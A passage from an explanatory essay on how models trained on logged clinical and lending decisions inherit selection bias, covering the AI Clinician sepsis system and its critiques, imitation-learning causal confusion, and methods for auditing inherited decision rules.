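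The second set of records came from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, who had undergone coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. These records contained more detailed diagnoses, so Schubert and colleagues could train a separate model for each form of heart disease and apply it to the American patients who had not been tested. They divided these American patients into ten equal groups by score. The rate of major cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring group to 30.5% in the highest with a model trained to detect blocked arteries, but fell from 34.3% to 5.7% with the model trained on unstable angina. A hospital that used the second model to choose whom to test would have started with its lowest-risk patients.

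Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to selective testing, which can make a normal ECG look like a warning sign among tested patients. A simpler explanation could account for part of it. The model learned to tell unstable angina from everything else, and more than a fifth of the ECGs in "everything else" came from patients with heart attacks. It could have learned that signs of a heart attack make unstable angina less likely, which would give the patients in most danger low scores even if doctors had tested everybody. Consistent with this, the model also did worse than chance (0.402) at predicting major cardiac events among the catheterised American patients.

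Another result fits the researchers' account less well. A type of heart attack called NSTEMI can also occur with a normal ECG, yet the model trained on it scored 0.680 on untested patients. NSTEMI was easier to detect from the Chongqing ECGs than unstable angina, so the two conditions may differ only in how easily they can be detected from an ECG.

A simulation isolates the effect of selective testing. A common correction is to reweight the tested patients to resemble the untested ones, but this left the AUROC at 0.378 when the weights depended only on the ECG. The AUROC rose to 0.638 when the weights also used the hidden warning sign that had prompted doctors to test. A model trained only on disease that the ECG could show also reached 0.638, without reweighting. Hospitals therefore need to record why doctors ordered a test, or choose a label that the model's inputs can reveal.

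Another approach is to model doctors' decisions together with the outcomes. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) does this for emergency patients whom doctors may admit to hospital and then to intensive care. Its model predicted deaths and admissions more accurately than models that ignored how patients were selected. The paper also found that women in MIMIC, a public database of hospital records, had to meet a slightly higher threshold than men for intensive care, but it does not explain why. If this makes women in intensive care sicker than the men there, a model trained only on intensive-care patients could overestimate the risk for women in general.

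### Where doctors' signals are enough

Doctors' actions carry information, and a hospital's model would often predict less well without it. A doctor can see that a patient is grey, confused or in more pain than the chart suggests. If the doctor then orders a test, the order reflects some of what the chart left out. Here the doctor's unrecorded observation is sound, and for some purposes it doesn't matter that the model gets it only through the test order.

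Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors order a troponin test for 200 of them, and 30% of those patients turn out to have had a heart attack. Of the 800 who are not tested, 2% have had one. A model whose only input is whether the test was ordered will predict 60 heart attacks in the first group and 16 in the second. The total of 76 is correct, and a manager can use it to plan beds and staff.

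The doctors gain little from the model. For the 200 people they tested, its score only reflects a suspicion they already had. If a patient's result comes back normal, a model that uses only the test order will still give a risk of 30%, which could lead to needless further tests. For the 800 they didn't test, it gives everyone a risk of 2%, so it cannot pick out the 16 whom the doctors missed.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models of this kind for staffing, planning and estimating the prognosis of whole groups of patients, and think they could also show patients their own prognosis in numbers. Van Geloven and colleagues also accept ordinary prediction models for planning care and offering psychological support. None of these uses relies on the prediction to change the treatment that produced it.

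Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also think such a model could help catch mistakes. If an image-reading model flags a patient's scan as dangerous, but the doctors' later orders suggest they consider the patient safe, somebody should look at the scan again. This works only if the image model learned from the scans and not from the doctors' reactions to them.

Even for planning, the model depends on doctors keeping their habits. If the emergency department starts testing everyone with chest pain, a test order no longer identifies the patients doctors are worried about. The old model will give all 1,000 people a risk of 30% and predict 300 heart attacks instead of 76.

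## Learning sepsis treatment from intensive-care records

Some researchers have also tried to learn from old records which treatment would have worked better, which predictions under current care do not show. The best-known system, the "AI Clinician", was developed by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) and recommends doses of two treatments for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the patient's organs. Their paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, estimated that the system's choices were on average reliably better than doctors'. But few past patients received the whole course of treatment that such a system recommends, and the records often omit why doctors treated a patient as they did.

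### How the AI Clinician works

Doctors treat the low blood pressure caused by sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when, so similar patients receive different doses. The developers hoped to use those differences to learn which doses work best.

Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* describes a system that analysed the records of 96,000 patients. That is roughly the number of admissions in the whole study, but the model learned its doses from fewer than 14,000, all to intensive care at one Boston teaching hospital. The researchers trained the model on 80% of 17,083 admissions there and used the rest to choose among 500 versions. They then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

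The developers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering algorithm used 48 facts, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to put the patient into one of 750 groups, called *states*. An *action* was one of five levels of fluid combined with one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible treatments. The only *reward* was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

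The developers then counted how often patients in each state who received each treatment moved to each other state. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the resulting estimate of the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ four hours later. The value of a treatment, assuming the best choices afterwards, is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

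where R is the reward and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The AI Clinician recommends the treatment with the highest value in each state. The developers excluded transitions that they had seen fewer than five times.

This is *off-policy learning*, because the data come from the doctors' policy and the aim is to find a different one. The reward is a real outcome, so the model does not simply copy the doctors. But the doctors decided who received which dose, and their reasons affect every estimate of T.

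For the 128 other units, the developers estimated a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The system recommended less fluid than doctors gave and would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations.

A rough calculation suggests that the AI Clinician's score of 84.5 is implausibly high. In those units, 16.4% of the patients died in hospital, which would give a value of 67.2 without discounting. The doctors' score was 56.9, so discounting apparently removed about 15%. With the same discount, the value would be about 85 if nobody had died. To score 84.5, the AI Clinician would therefore have had to prevent almost every death. Discounting reduces the value less for shorter stays, which might explain part of the difference, but then the estimate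 depends on patients with unusually short stays.

### Estimating the value of a policy nobody has followed

The developers obtained these figures by *importance weighting*, a standard way to evaluate one policy with data from another. Write π₀ for the logging policy, here the doctors', and π₁ for the new one. Let H be a patient's whole record and R(H) its reward. The chance that policy π produces this record is

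$$P_\pi(H) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

The value of π₁ is the average reward over the records it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by the probability under π₀ turns this into an average over the records that doctors really produced:

$$V(\pi_1) = \sum_H P_{\pi_1}(H)\,R(H) = \sum_H P_{\pi_0}(H)\,\frac{P_{\pi_1}(H)}{P_{\pi_0}(H)}\,R(H)$$

In the fraction, the starting state and all the T terms cancel, which leaves the weight of each record:

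$$w(H) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

An analyst can therefore evaluate π₁ without knowing how patients respond to treatment. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20 of 100 similar patients, and 15 of those 20 survived. If π₁ would give everyone the high dose, each of the 20 has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the other 80 have a weight of zero. The estimate is that 15 × 5 = 75 of the 100 patients would survive under π₁.

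If doctors had never given the high dose to such patients, every record would have zero weight, and the data would contain no evidence about the new policy. This would violate the overlap condition, which is much harder to satisfy with long records because a single disagreement reduces a record's weight to zero. A fixed policy that agrees with doctors on 80% of steps, independently at each step, matches only 0.8²⁰ = 1.2% of 20-step records.

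Five months before the AI Clinician was published, three of its developers had co-written a paper on this problem, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The team trained a similar sepsis model and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment at every step. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each patient state matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

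The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. This is because a shorter record has fewer steps where the policy could differ from the treatment given. A policy with an 80% chance of agreeing at each step would match 41% of four-step records but only 5.5% of 13-step ones.

The AI Clinician's developers reduced the problem by evaluating a policy that chose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the remaining 1%. No record then has a weight of exactly zero, but a single disagreement still makes a record count about 2,400 times less, other things being equal. The developers also divided by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

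### Never treating anyone scores well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the original paper's 500 versions of the model. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same with one of their estimators. The only records that match such a policy are those of patients who were given neither treatment, and doctors withhold both when a patient is relatively well.

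The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the estimate for the no-treatment policy reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy could not have the same problem because it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. If the evaluation had favoured leaving patients untreated, they argued, the AI Clinician would have recommended that.

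Their answer deals with only one form of the bias. It does not show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were typical, because even a policy that recommends treatment can match the care given to an unusually healthy group. The distribution of the weights would have been more useful evidence, and Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers always to examine it.

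### Reasons missing from the records

Importance weighting also assumes that π₀ accounts for everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state, but doctors can see that 500 are much sicker. The doctors treat 90% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others.

| | Patients | Treated | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated | Deaths |
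|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 500 | 450 | 40% | 60% | 210 |
| Less sick | 500 | 50 | 4% | 10% | 47 |

The treatment helps both groups, but 182 of the 500 treated patients die, compared with 75 of the 500 untreated ones. An analyst who has only the recorded state sees that doctors treated half the patients, so she gives each untreated record a weight of 2. She then estimates that 150 of the 1,000 patients would die if doctors treated nobody, but the true number is 350.

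If the data included the doctors' observation, the weights would be 10 for an untreated sicker patient and 1.11 for an untreated patient in the other group. The estimate would then be 10 × 30 + 1.11 × 45 = 350, which is correct. Adding more patients whose records lack that observation would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

Real policies show signs of this. Gottesman and colleagues found that models tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died. The asthma finding in pneumonia had a similar cause. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) adds that grouping patients into states can itself create the bias. If one state contains patients who respond differently to treatment, the model will recommend too little treatment, even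 when the original records contain the facts that distinguish them.

The grouping can also make recommendations arbitrary. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the algorithm's random starting point, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on 26% of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement with that first policy fell to 14%.

In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues looked for such problems in the AI Clinician by rebuilding it from its developers' public code. They used the model to simulate what would happen to particular patients and compared the results with doctors' notes. For one man who had died, the model predicted survival in all five simulations if he received restricted fluids and vasopressors. His notes showed that he had advanced lung cancer, and that he, his family and his doctors had chosen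 comfort over further aggressive treatment. The model had no field for the cancer, and its reward depended only on survival.

### Four-hour steps

Vasopressors can change a patient's blood pressure within minutes, but the model has only one summary for every four hours. Jeter and colleagues describe how this could mislead it. If a patient's blood pressure plunges and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, the four-hour average may look normal. The record then seems to show a doctor giving the drug to someone who didn't need it.

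Jeter and colleagues also built their own version with one-hour steps. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during many hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is weak evidence against the original, because they used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and wrote their own code, as the developers had not yet released theirs. The developers objected to judging a policy by one selected patient and pointed out that the patient's real doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours. They conceded that four-hour steps were "quite coarse" and called them an initial compromise.

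The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include some credit for keeping blood pressure up. The developers replied that in earlier trials, treatments that improved such short-term measurements had sometimes worsened survival. That is a good reason to make survival the goal, but it means training the model on up to 20 decisions with only one number, at the end of a stay, to show how good they were.

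Ji and colleagues found firmer evidence of a timing problem because they used the original code. Of the patients in the training data who left intensive care and survived, 4.9% were on vasopressors in their last four-hour step. In the model's simulations of its own policy, the figure was 52.8%. Doctors normally take patients off these drugs and watch them before moving them out of intensive care, so the model's policy relied on a kind of discharge that rarely happens.

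This happened partly because the developers cut each record after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual outcome to the last step. A patient who was still critically ill at step 20 but later recovered therefore appears to go straight from intensive treatment to survival. The developers had defended the model by showing that its simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps, almost the same as the real 14.42. Ji and colleagues showed that the distributions differed despite the similar averages, with far too many very short stays in the simulations.

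### Recommendations that rest on six patients

One woman in the Boston data was recovering well from heart surgery. Patients in her state usually received 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The rebuilt AI Clinician recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial dose of vasopressor. Ji and colleagues traced this to six patients in the training data who had received that combination and had all survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 died.

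Six survivors out of six is very weak evidence that the aggressive treatment works better than the usual one, which had 148 survivors out of 161. If the aggressive treatment had the same survival rate as the usual one, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The model used only the averages, so it could not account for the small number of patients. With up to 25 treatments in each state, the highest average will often belong to a treatment that few patients received.

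The developers had argued in 2019 that their system avoided rare choices. In 513 of the 750 states, at least 5% of past decisions matched its recommendation. In the other 237, doctors had made the recommended choice less than 5% of the time. In the 100 states where the recommendation was rarest, Ji and colleagues found that doctors had followed it 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. These 100 states made up 26% of the steps in the training data. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of them, but the model recommended one in 87.

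Restricting a model's choices can also produce odd recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues trained a model that could decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, and it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors used one. The model had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but a breathing tube was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

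### Lower mortality when doses match

The developers' other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients who received the recommended dose and higher among those who received more or less. Plotted against the difference between the actual and recommended doses, mortality forms a U. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own model and found a convincing U. They also got U shapes from a policy that chose treatments at random and from one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

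Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with dose. Most recommended doses are small compared with the largest doses doctors give, so patients whose dose was close to the recommendation had often just received little of the drug. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the AI Clinician's developers acknowledged that these graphs also count a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little as a perfect match.

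Researchers still use this kind of evidence. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* describes a newer model, trained on more than 3,500 patients and tested on nearly 11,000 others, and reports better results among patients whose care matched the model's recommendations. Unless the researchers have ruled out the explanation above, that finding is weak evidence that following the model would help.

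### Testing at the bedside

The developers replied that the 2018 system was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, and that it needed prospective trials.

Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a listing of a later study, describes two steps in that direction. In the first, off-duty intensive-care doctors looked at the system's recommendations for batches of British patient data, so that their decisions affected no patients. In the second, the system was to run in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. A copy of the study's registry entry, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, gives a target of 64 participants and a planned finish in June 2023. The entry dates from February 2023, and its status is now "unknown".

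Even if completed, the study could not have shown that the system saves lives, because it was observational and far too small. A randomised trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 19% to 17% would need about 11,600 patients. No such trial of the AI Clinician appears to have taken place.

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence for using AI to adjust fluids is still retrospective. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, another review from that year, finds that most intensive-care models are still in development or validation.

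Randomised trials have tested treatments similar to the AI Clinician's average advice of less fluid and more vasopressor. The first of these reviews concludes that recent trials favour neither generous nor restricted fluids early in treatment. *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that giving vasopressin, a vasopressor, earlier did not reduce deaths from septic shock. These results make a large benefit from the average advice less likely, but they do not settle whether adjusting doses to each patient, the developers' main idea, would help.

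### Staying close to the doctors

One response to these problems is to keep the new policy close to the old one. The new policy can then avoid treatments that few patients received, and more records will match it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

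A common way to do this is to subtract a penalty for departing from the logging policy. In each state, the method chooses the probabilities π₁(a | s) that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The first sum is the expected value of the treatment. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and α sets the price of each unit of distance. The solution is

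$$\pi_1(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

so the new policy starts with the doctors' habits and shifts towards treatments with higher estimated value. A treatment that doctors never gave keeps a probability of zero, however good the model thinks it is.

For the woman recovering from surgery, α determines which treatment the new policy prefers. If we simplify by using the average reward of the patients who received each treatment as its value, the aggressive treatment has a value of 100 and the usual one, which doctors chose about 27 times as often, has a value of 83.9. The new policy still prefers the usual treatment by about five to one when α is 10, but it prefers the aggressive one by about 120 to one when α is 2. The preference switches when α is about 4.9.

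The records don't show which α is right. A high value would have protected this patient from a recommendation based on six people. But if those six had survived because the treatment really was better, the same value would have kept doctors giving the worse one. If α is high enough, the model just reproduces current practice. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024) describes a sepsis model whose recommendations largely overlapped with the doctors', although it gave less fluid on average. Its developers suspect that it imitated the doctors because over 91% of patients in the data had survived, which left few failures to learn from.

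The penalty also preserves habits that have no medical basis. Developers have to estimate π₀ from recorded features, just as a bank's model estimates the chance of approval. If doctors had been slower to give vasopressors to patients who spoke little English, the estimate of π₀ would include that delay, either directly or through features correlated with language. The new policy would then be penalized for treating those patients sooner.

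A method that moves further away has to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that patients in similar states respond alike. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* calculates confidence bounds for its estimates, which can show doctors when a recommendation rests on few patients. These bounds would help in the example of the six survivors. But bounds based on the number of patients do not account for reasons missing from the records, and in the example of the 1,000 patients they would narrow around the wrong answer as the data grew.

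Avoiding the choice between the two requires new data. Gottesman and colleagues suggested in 2018 that algorithms could propose small changes to current practice that are worth exploring. Where doctors disagree about a dose, a hospital could pick at random from the doses they consider reasonable, much as Monedo approved some loans at random to learn about people it normally refused.

### The brake light on the dashboard

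Developers use *imitation learning* when they want a model to copy an expert, not improve on one. The simplest form trains a model to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. The labels are the expert's decisions, so the model learns the expert's faults. It can also fail to learn the expert's skill, because the records contain traces of the decisions it is supposed to predict.

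*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car. A camera behind the driver records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on the video can predict braking very well from the light alone. But when the model drives the car, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so the model never starts braking for a pedestrian. If the developers cover the dashboard, the model has to learn from the road, and it drives better despite having less information.

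A test on recorded drives would not reveal the fault. Suppose a driver's record has 1,000 moments, and the driver starts braking at 25 of them and stops at another 25. A model that always repeats the previous action is right 95% of the time, but it is wrong at the 50 moments that matter, when the driver starts or stops braking.

The paper used the brake light as an illustration and tested the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. The researchers trained one set of models on ordinary game screens and another on screens that also displayed the expert's previous action. Both sets predicted the expert's moves almost perfectly on held-out records. But when the models played the games, those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did.

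As a remedy, the researchers trained a single network that could work with any subset of the features, then searched for the right subset. They either let versions using different subsets play and compared their scores, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed. A hospital could use only the second method, asking doctors about selected cases, because it could not try out versions on patients.

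Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) later showed, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, that a model can repeat the expert's last action without being shown it, by inferring it from several recent observations. They improved performance by training the model to discard information about that action beyond what it needed to predict the next one.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue instead that the fault lies in a change of data, not in confusion about causes. The model learns from situations the expert got into but has to act in situations created by its own mistakes. On this view, developers don't need to search for the true causes. They should train the model on the situations it gets itself into, which they can generate with a simulator. The researchers also found that plain imitation did very well on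 several standard benchmarks, which they considered too easy to show how errors build up in real use.

In intensive care, a patient on a vasopressor at four o'clock is usually still on it at eight, so the last dose is an easy way to predict the next one. But a developer who hides earlier doses to prevent copying adds another unrecorded input, because doctors have good reasons to consider those doses, which affect both what they do next and how the patient fares. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, found that simple models of doctors' decisions fitted substantially worse when they left out the patient's history entirely.

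## How to detect an old rule inside a model

Auditors can look for an old rule in a model's calculations or in the records it learned from. The correspondence test and the rescoring of Rotterdam's welfare recipients show whether a feature the auditor already suspects changes the score. Other methods can find features nobody suspected, or help separate an inherited penalty from a real difference in risk. Each needs data that many institutions do not have.

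### Whether a model uses a proxy

The simplest check is to train a second model to predict the missing attribute from the inputs. In the loan example, the bank would need to find out where some applicants lived to train this model. Guessing that all applicants with feature S, and no others, live in district D would be right for 870 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 700 for guessing that nobody lives there.

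A good guess shows only that the model could have reconstructed the district. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that accepts applicants from a mixture of mainly white and mainly black postcodes. Postcode reveals race, but the bank's choice of postcodes is unrelated to race. The paper's test therefore searches a model's code for a step whose result is strongly associated with the protected trait and whose result, if changed, would change the model's decisions.

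If U is the result of the step and Z is the trait, the strength of the association is

$$d(U,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(U \mid Z) + H(Z \mid U)}{H(U,Z)}$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is one if U and Z reveal each other exactly and zero if they are unrelated. The association has to run in both directions because a file with enough features will reveal almost any trait, so a one-way test would flag nearly every model. The step's influence is the chance that a decision changes when the analyst replaces the step's result for one random applicant with the result for another.

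With a cut-off of 50%, the model in the loan example has a single step, which checks for S. Its association with living in D is 0.24. Its influence is 0.43, because two random applicants differ in S 43% of the time. An auditor sets a threshold for each number. If a step exceeds both thresholds, a person judges whether the bank has a good reason to use it.

Searching the code can reveal a proxy that a comparison of results would miss. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that hides its use of race by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan. For example, it could make offers to the more interested half of white applicants and the less interested half of black applicants. Both groups would then receive offers at the same rate, but the code would still contain the step that separates white postcodes from black ones.

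Datta and colleagues tried the test on records of about 48,000 people. They removed gender, trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a high predicted income as an approved loan. The first split in the tree depended on relationship status, which revealed most people's gender because its values included "husband" and "wife".

They found much less in a Japanese dataset of 125 credit applicants, although its files include an expert's rule for refusing credit to unemployed, unmarried women. After they removed gender and trained a decision tree, its decisions had an association with gender of only 0.005. The first split, on unemployment, had an association of 0.020, and a lender could defend using unemployment. The tree may not have learned the rule from so few applicants, but an auditor who relied on this result would have had little reason to suspect the rule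 existed.

The auditor needs the model's code and each person's protected trait, which the institution may never have recorded. The test can also miss many weak proxies that together have a strong effect, and Datta and colleagues had not extended it to deep neural networks. Their definition of proxy use depends on how the program is written, so two programs that make identical decisions can get different results, and a developer can hide a proxy by rewriting the program. The researchers prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once, so this weakness is hard to avoid.

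### Comparing decisions with outcomes

Finding a proxy does not show why the model penalises it. In the loan example, people with S might repay less often. An analyst can check by measuring how well the proxy predicts both the old decision and the later outcome. S lowers the chance of approval by 41 percentage points. If approved borrowers repay 90% of the time with or without S, that suggests the penalty came from the officers' rule.

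Selective labels can make this comparison misleading. Suppose the officers never considered the district. They asked applicants about their work and approved those with steady jobs, but did not record the answers. In district D, 20% of applicants have steady jobs, compared with 80% elsewhere. Applicants with steady jobs repay 90% of the time, and the others repay 50% of the time.

| | Approved by officers | Approved borrowers who repay | All applicants who would repay |
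|---|---|---|---|
| With S | 33.5% | 90% | 63.4% |
| Without S | 74.8% | 90% | 79.9% |

People with S are now about 16 points less likely to repay, but the bank's records are identical to what they would be if the officers had simply penalised residents of D. If officers hold residents of D to a higher standard, bias reversal can also make S look like a sign of reliability.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) compared decisions with outcomes at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, with more than 800 features for each. One model predicted whether staff would investigate a referral. Another, trained only on investigated referrals, predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home within two years.

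The researchers also looked at referrals that staff almost always dismissed. If the placement model rates such referrals as high risk, at least one of the two models is wrong. On the real data it gave them fairly low scores, so the researchers found no sign that staff were routinely dismissing dangerous cases. This evidence is weak because the placement model was trained on few outcomes for referrals of this kind, and the staff model gave few referrals a high probability of dismissal.

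In a second experiment, the researchers altered the labels so that staff dismissed many more referrals and were always right to do so. The placement model, trained on the remaining cases, now overestimated the risk of referrals that staff had correctly dismissed. An auditor who trusted the model would have accused the staff of following a baseless rule. Testing the model on investigated referrals did not reveal the problem.

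De-Arteaga and colleagues' remedy is to accept the staff's judgement wherever staff almost all agree. This improved the model in the altered data, which was designed so that the staff were right, but it would not help an auditor looking for a prejudice the staff share.

### Officers who decide differently

Disagreement between staff can supply some of the missing outcomes. If a bank assigns applicants to officers at random, a lenient officer will approve some people whom a strict one would have refused, and the bank will learn whether they repay. Li and colleagues used such differences between recruiters to check their hiring study. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) works out what can be learned from these differences.

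Let Z be the officer, D the decision (one for approval) and Y repayment. Under an extra assumption, the repayment rate among all applicants with features x is

$$P(\text{repay} \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY, Z \mid x)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z \mid x)}$$

With two officers, the estimated repayment rate is the number of extra repaid loans that the lenient officer makes, divided by the number of extra approvals. Suppose each officer sees 100 applicants with the same recorded features. The strict officer approves 40, of whom 36 repay, and the lenient officer approves 80, of whom 66 repay. The 40 extra approvals produce 30 extra repaid loans, so the estimated rate for all such applicants is 75%, compared with 85% among the borrowers the two officers approved.

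The extra assumption is that the people on whom the officers differ are, in effect, typical of all applicants with those features. This is true if the file contains everything that predicts repayment, or if all the officers respond to unrecorded facts in the same way and each officer adds a fixed amount to the chance of approval. But if both officers rank people by the same unrecorded impression and the lenient one goes further down the list, the extra approvals come from the middle of the list, and the formula will usually be wrong.

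Without this assumption, Chen and colleagues obtain a range:

$$\max_z E[DY \mid x,z] \;\le\; P(\text{repay} \mid x) \;\le\; \min_z E[DY + 1 - D \mid x,z]$$

The lower limit is the repayment rate if nobody the officer refused would have repaid, and the upper limit is the rate if all of them would have. The strict officer's records are consistent with any rate from 36% to 96%, and the lenient officer's with any rate from 66% to 86%. Because the applicants are comparable, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 66% and 86%. An auditor can calculate this range separately for people with and without S. If the two ranges do not overlap, the groups differ in repayment.

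Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 home loans with known repayment. They simulated ten loan officers who relied partly on information hidden from the model, then removed the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. The more the officers relied on the hidden information, the more the new methods improved on training with approved loans alone. The method based on ranges did better than the one based on the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption held. The researchers suggest this is because the formula involves a ratio that is hard to estimate. The experiment shows that the approach can work when officers behave as simulated, but real officers may behave differently.

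This method is little help in detecting a rule that all the staff apply equally. If every officer approves 20% of applicants in district D and 90% of those borrowers repay, each officer's records give the same range for the district's true repayment rate, 18% to 98%.

### Searching for cut-offs

Written rules often contain a number, such as a minimum income, and the chance of a favourable decision jumps at that point. An auditor can search the logged decisions for such jumps without knowing anyone's later outcome. Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018) automated this search in *Automated Local Regression Discontinuity Design Discovery*.

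Their method starts by fitting a smooth model of how the chance of a decision varies with the features. Near a sharp cut-off, this model is too high on one side and too low on the other. For each case, the method takes the most similar cases and divides them in two in many different directions. It then compares how well the decisions fit a model with a jump, L₁, and one without, L₀:

$$\mathrm{LLR} = \max_{\text{splits}} \ln\frac{L_1}{L_0}$$

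Because the search tests so many splits, some will look convincing by chance. The researchers repeat the search on simulated data with no jumps, and keep a result from the real data only if it scores higher than the best result in at least 95% of the simulations.

In the records of 2,606 pupils, the search found that those who scored below 215 on a mathematics test had received extra teaching or a similar intervention. It also detected academic probation among 44,362 students at a Canadian university, and correctly ranked the distance from the required grade as the most important of four numerical features. In data on 2.2 million emergency-department visits, it found jumps in insurance coverage at age 19 and at 23 years and 3 months, which matched rules about how long young Americans could stay on their parents' insurance. Another jump, at 16 years and 10 months, matched no rule that Herlands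 and colleagues had been looking for. Because the method doesn't identify causes, someone would still have to find out what produced that jump.

If the search finds a cut-off in the old decisions, the auditor can check whether the model's scores change sharply at the same point. A cut-off also helps the auditor estimate how the decision itself changed later outcomes. Pupils who scored 214 are probably very similar to those who scored 215, so a difference in their later results shows what the intervention achieved. An earlier study had estimated the effect at 10 points on the later test. Estimates from the cut-offs the search found ranged from 5.9 to 9.9, depending on the statistical method.

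The search works only with numerical features. It would miss a list of districts to avoid, because the list has no cut-off, although it might find a boundary if the records included map coordinates. In simulations, the search did worse with more numerical features. The smooth model also has to be simple enough not to follow the jump, so Herlands and colleagues rule out deep neural networks for this step.

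Cut-offs may also differ between groups. *Automated Detection of Interpretable Causal Inference Opportunities* gives the example of blood sugar thresholds for diabetes. If one bank branch requires an income of $30,000 and another of the same size requires $35,000, the combined records will show two jumps of 50 percentage points in the approval rate instead of one of 100. With ten branches and ten thresholds, each jump would be only ten points and could be hard to distinguish from noise.

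### Fitting a readable model to the decisions

An auditor can also fit an interpretable model to the logged decisions and read off the rule that best describes them. This can reveal habits that staff have never written down. The method requires a record of what staff knew when they made each decision, but not of how the decisions turned out.

Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, used this approach to study antibiotic prescribing in intensive care. A neural network processes the patient's earlier measurements and treatments and produces a set of weights, θ, for a simple logistic regression. The regression uses these weights to predict the doctor's next decision, a, from the latest measurements, x:

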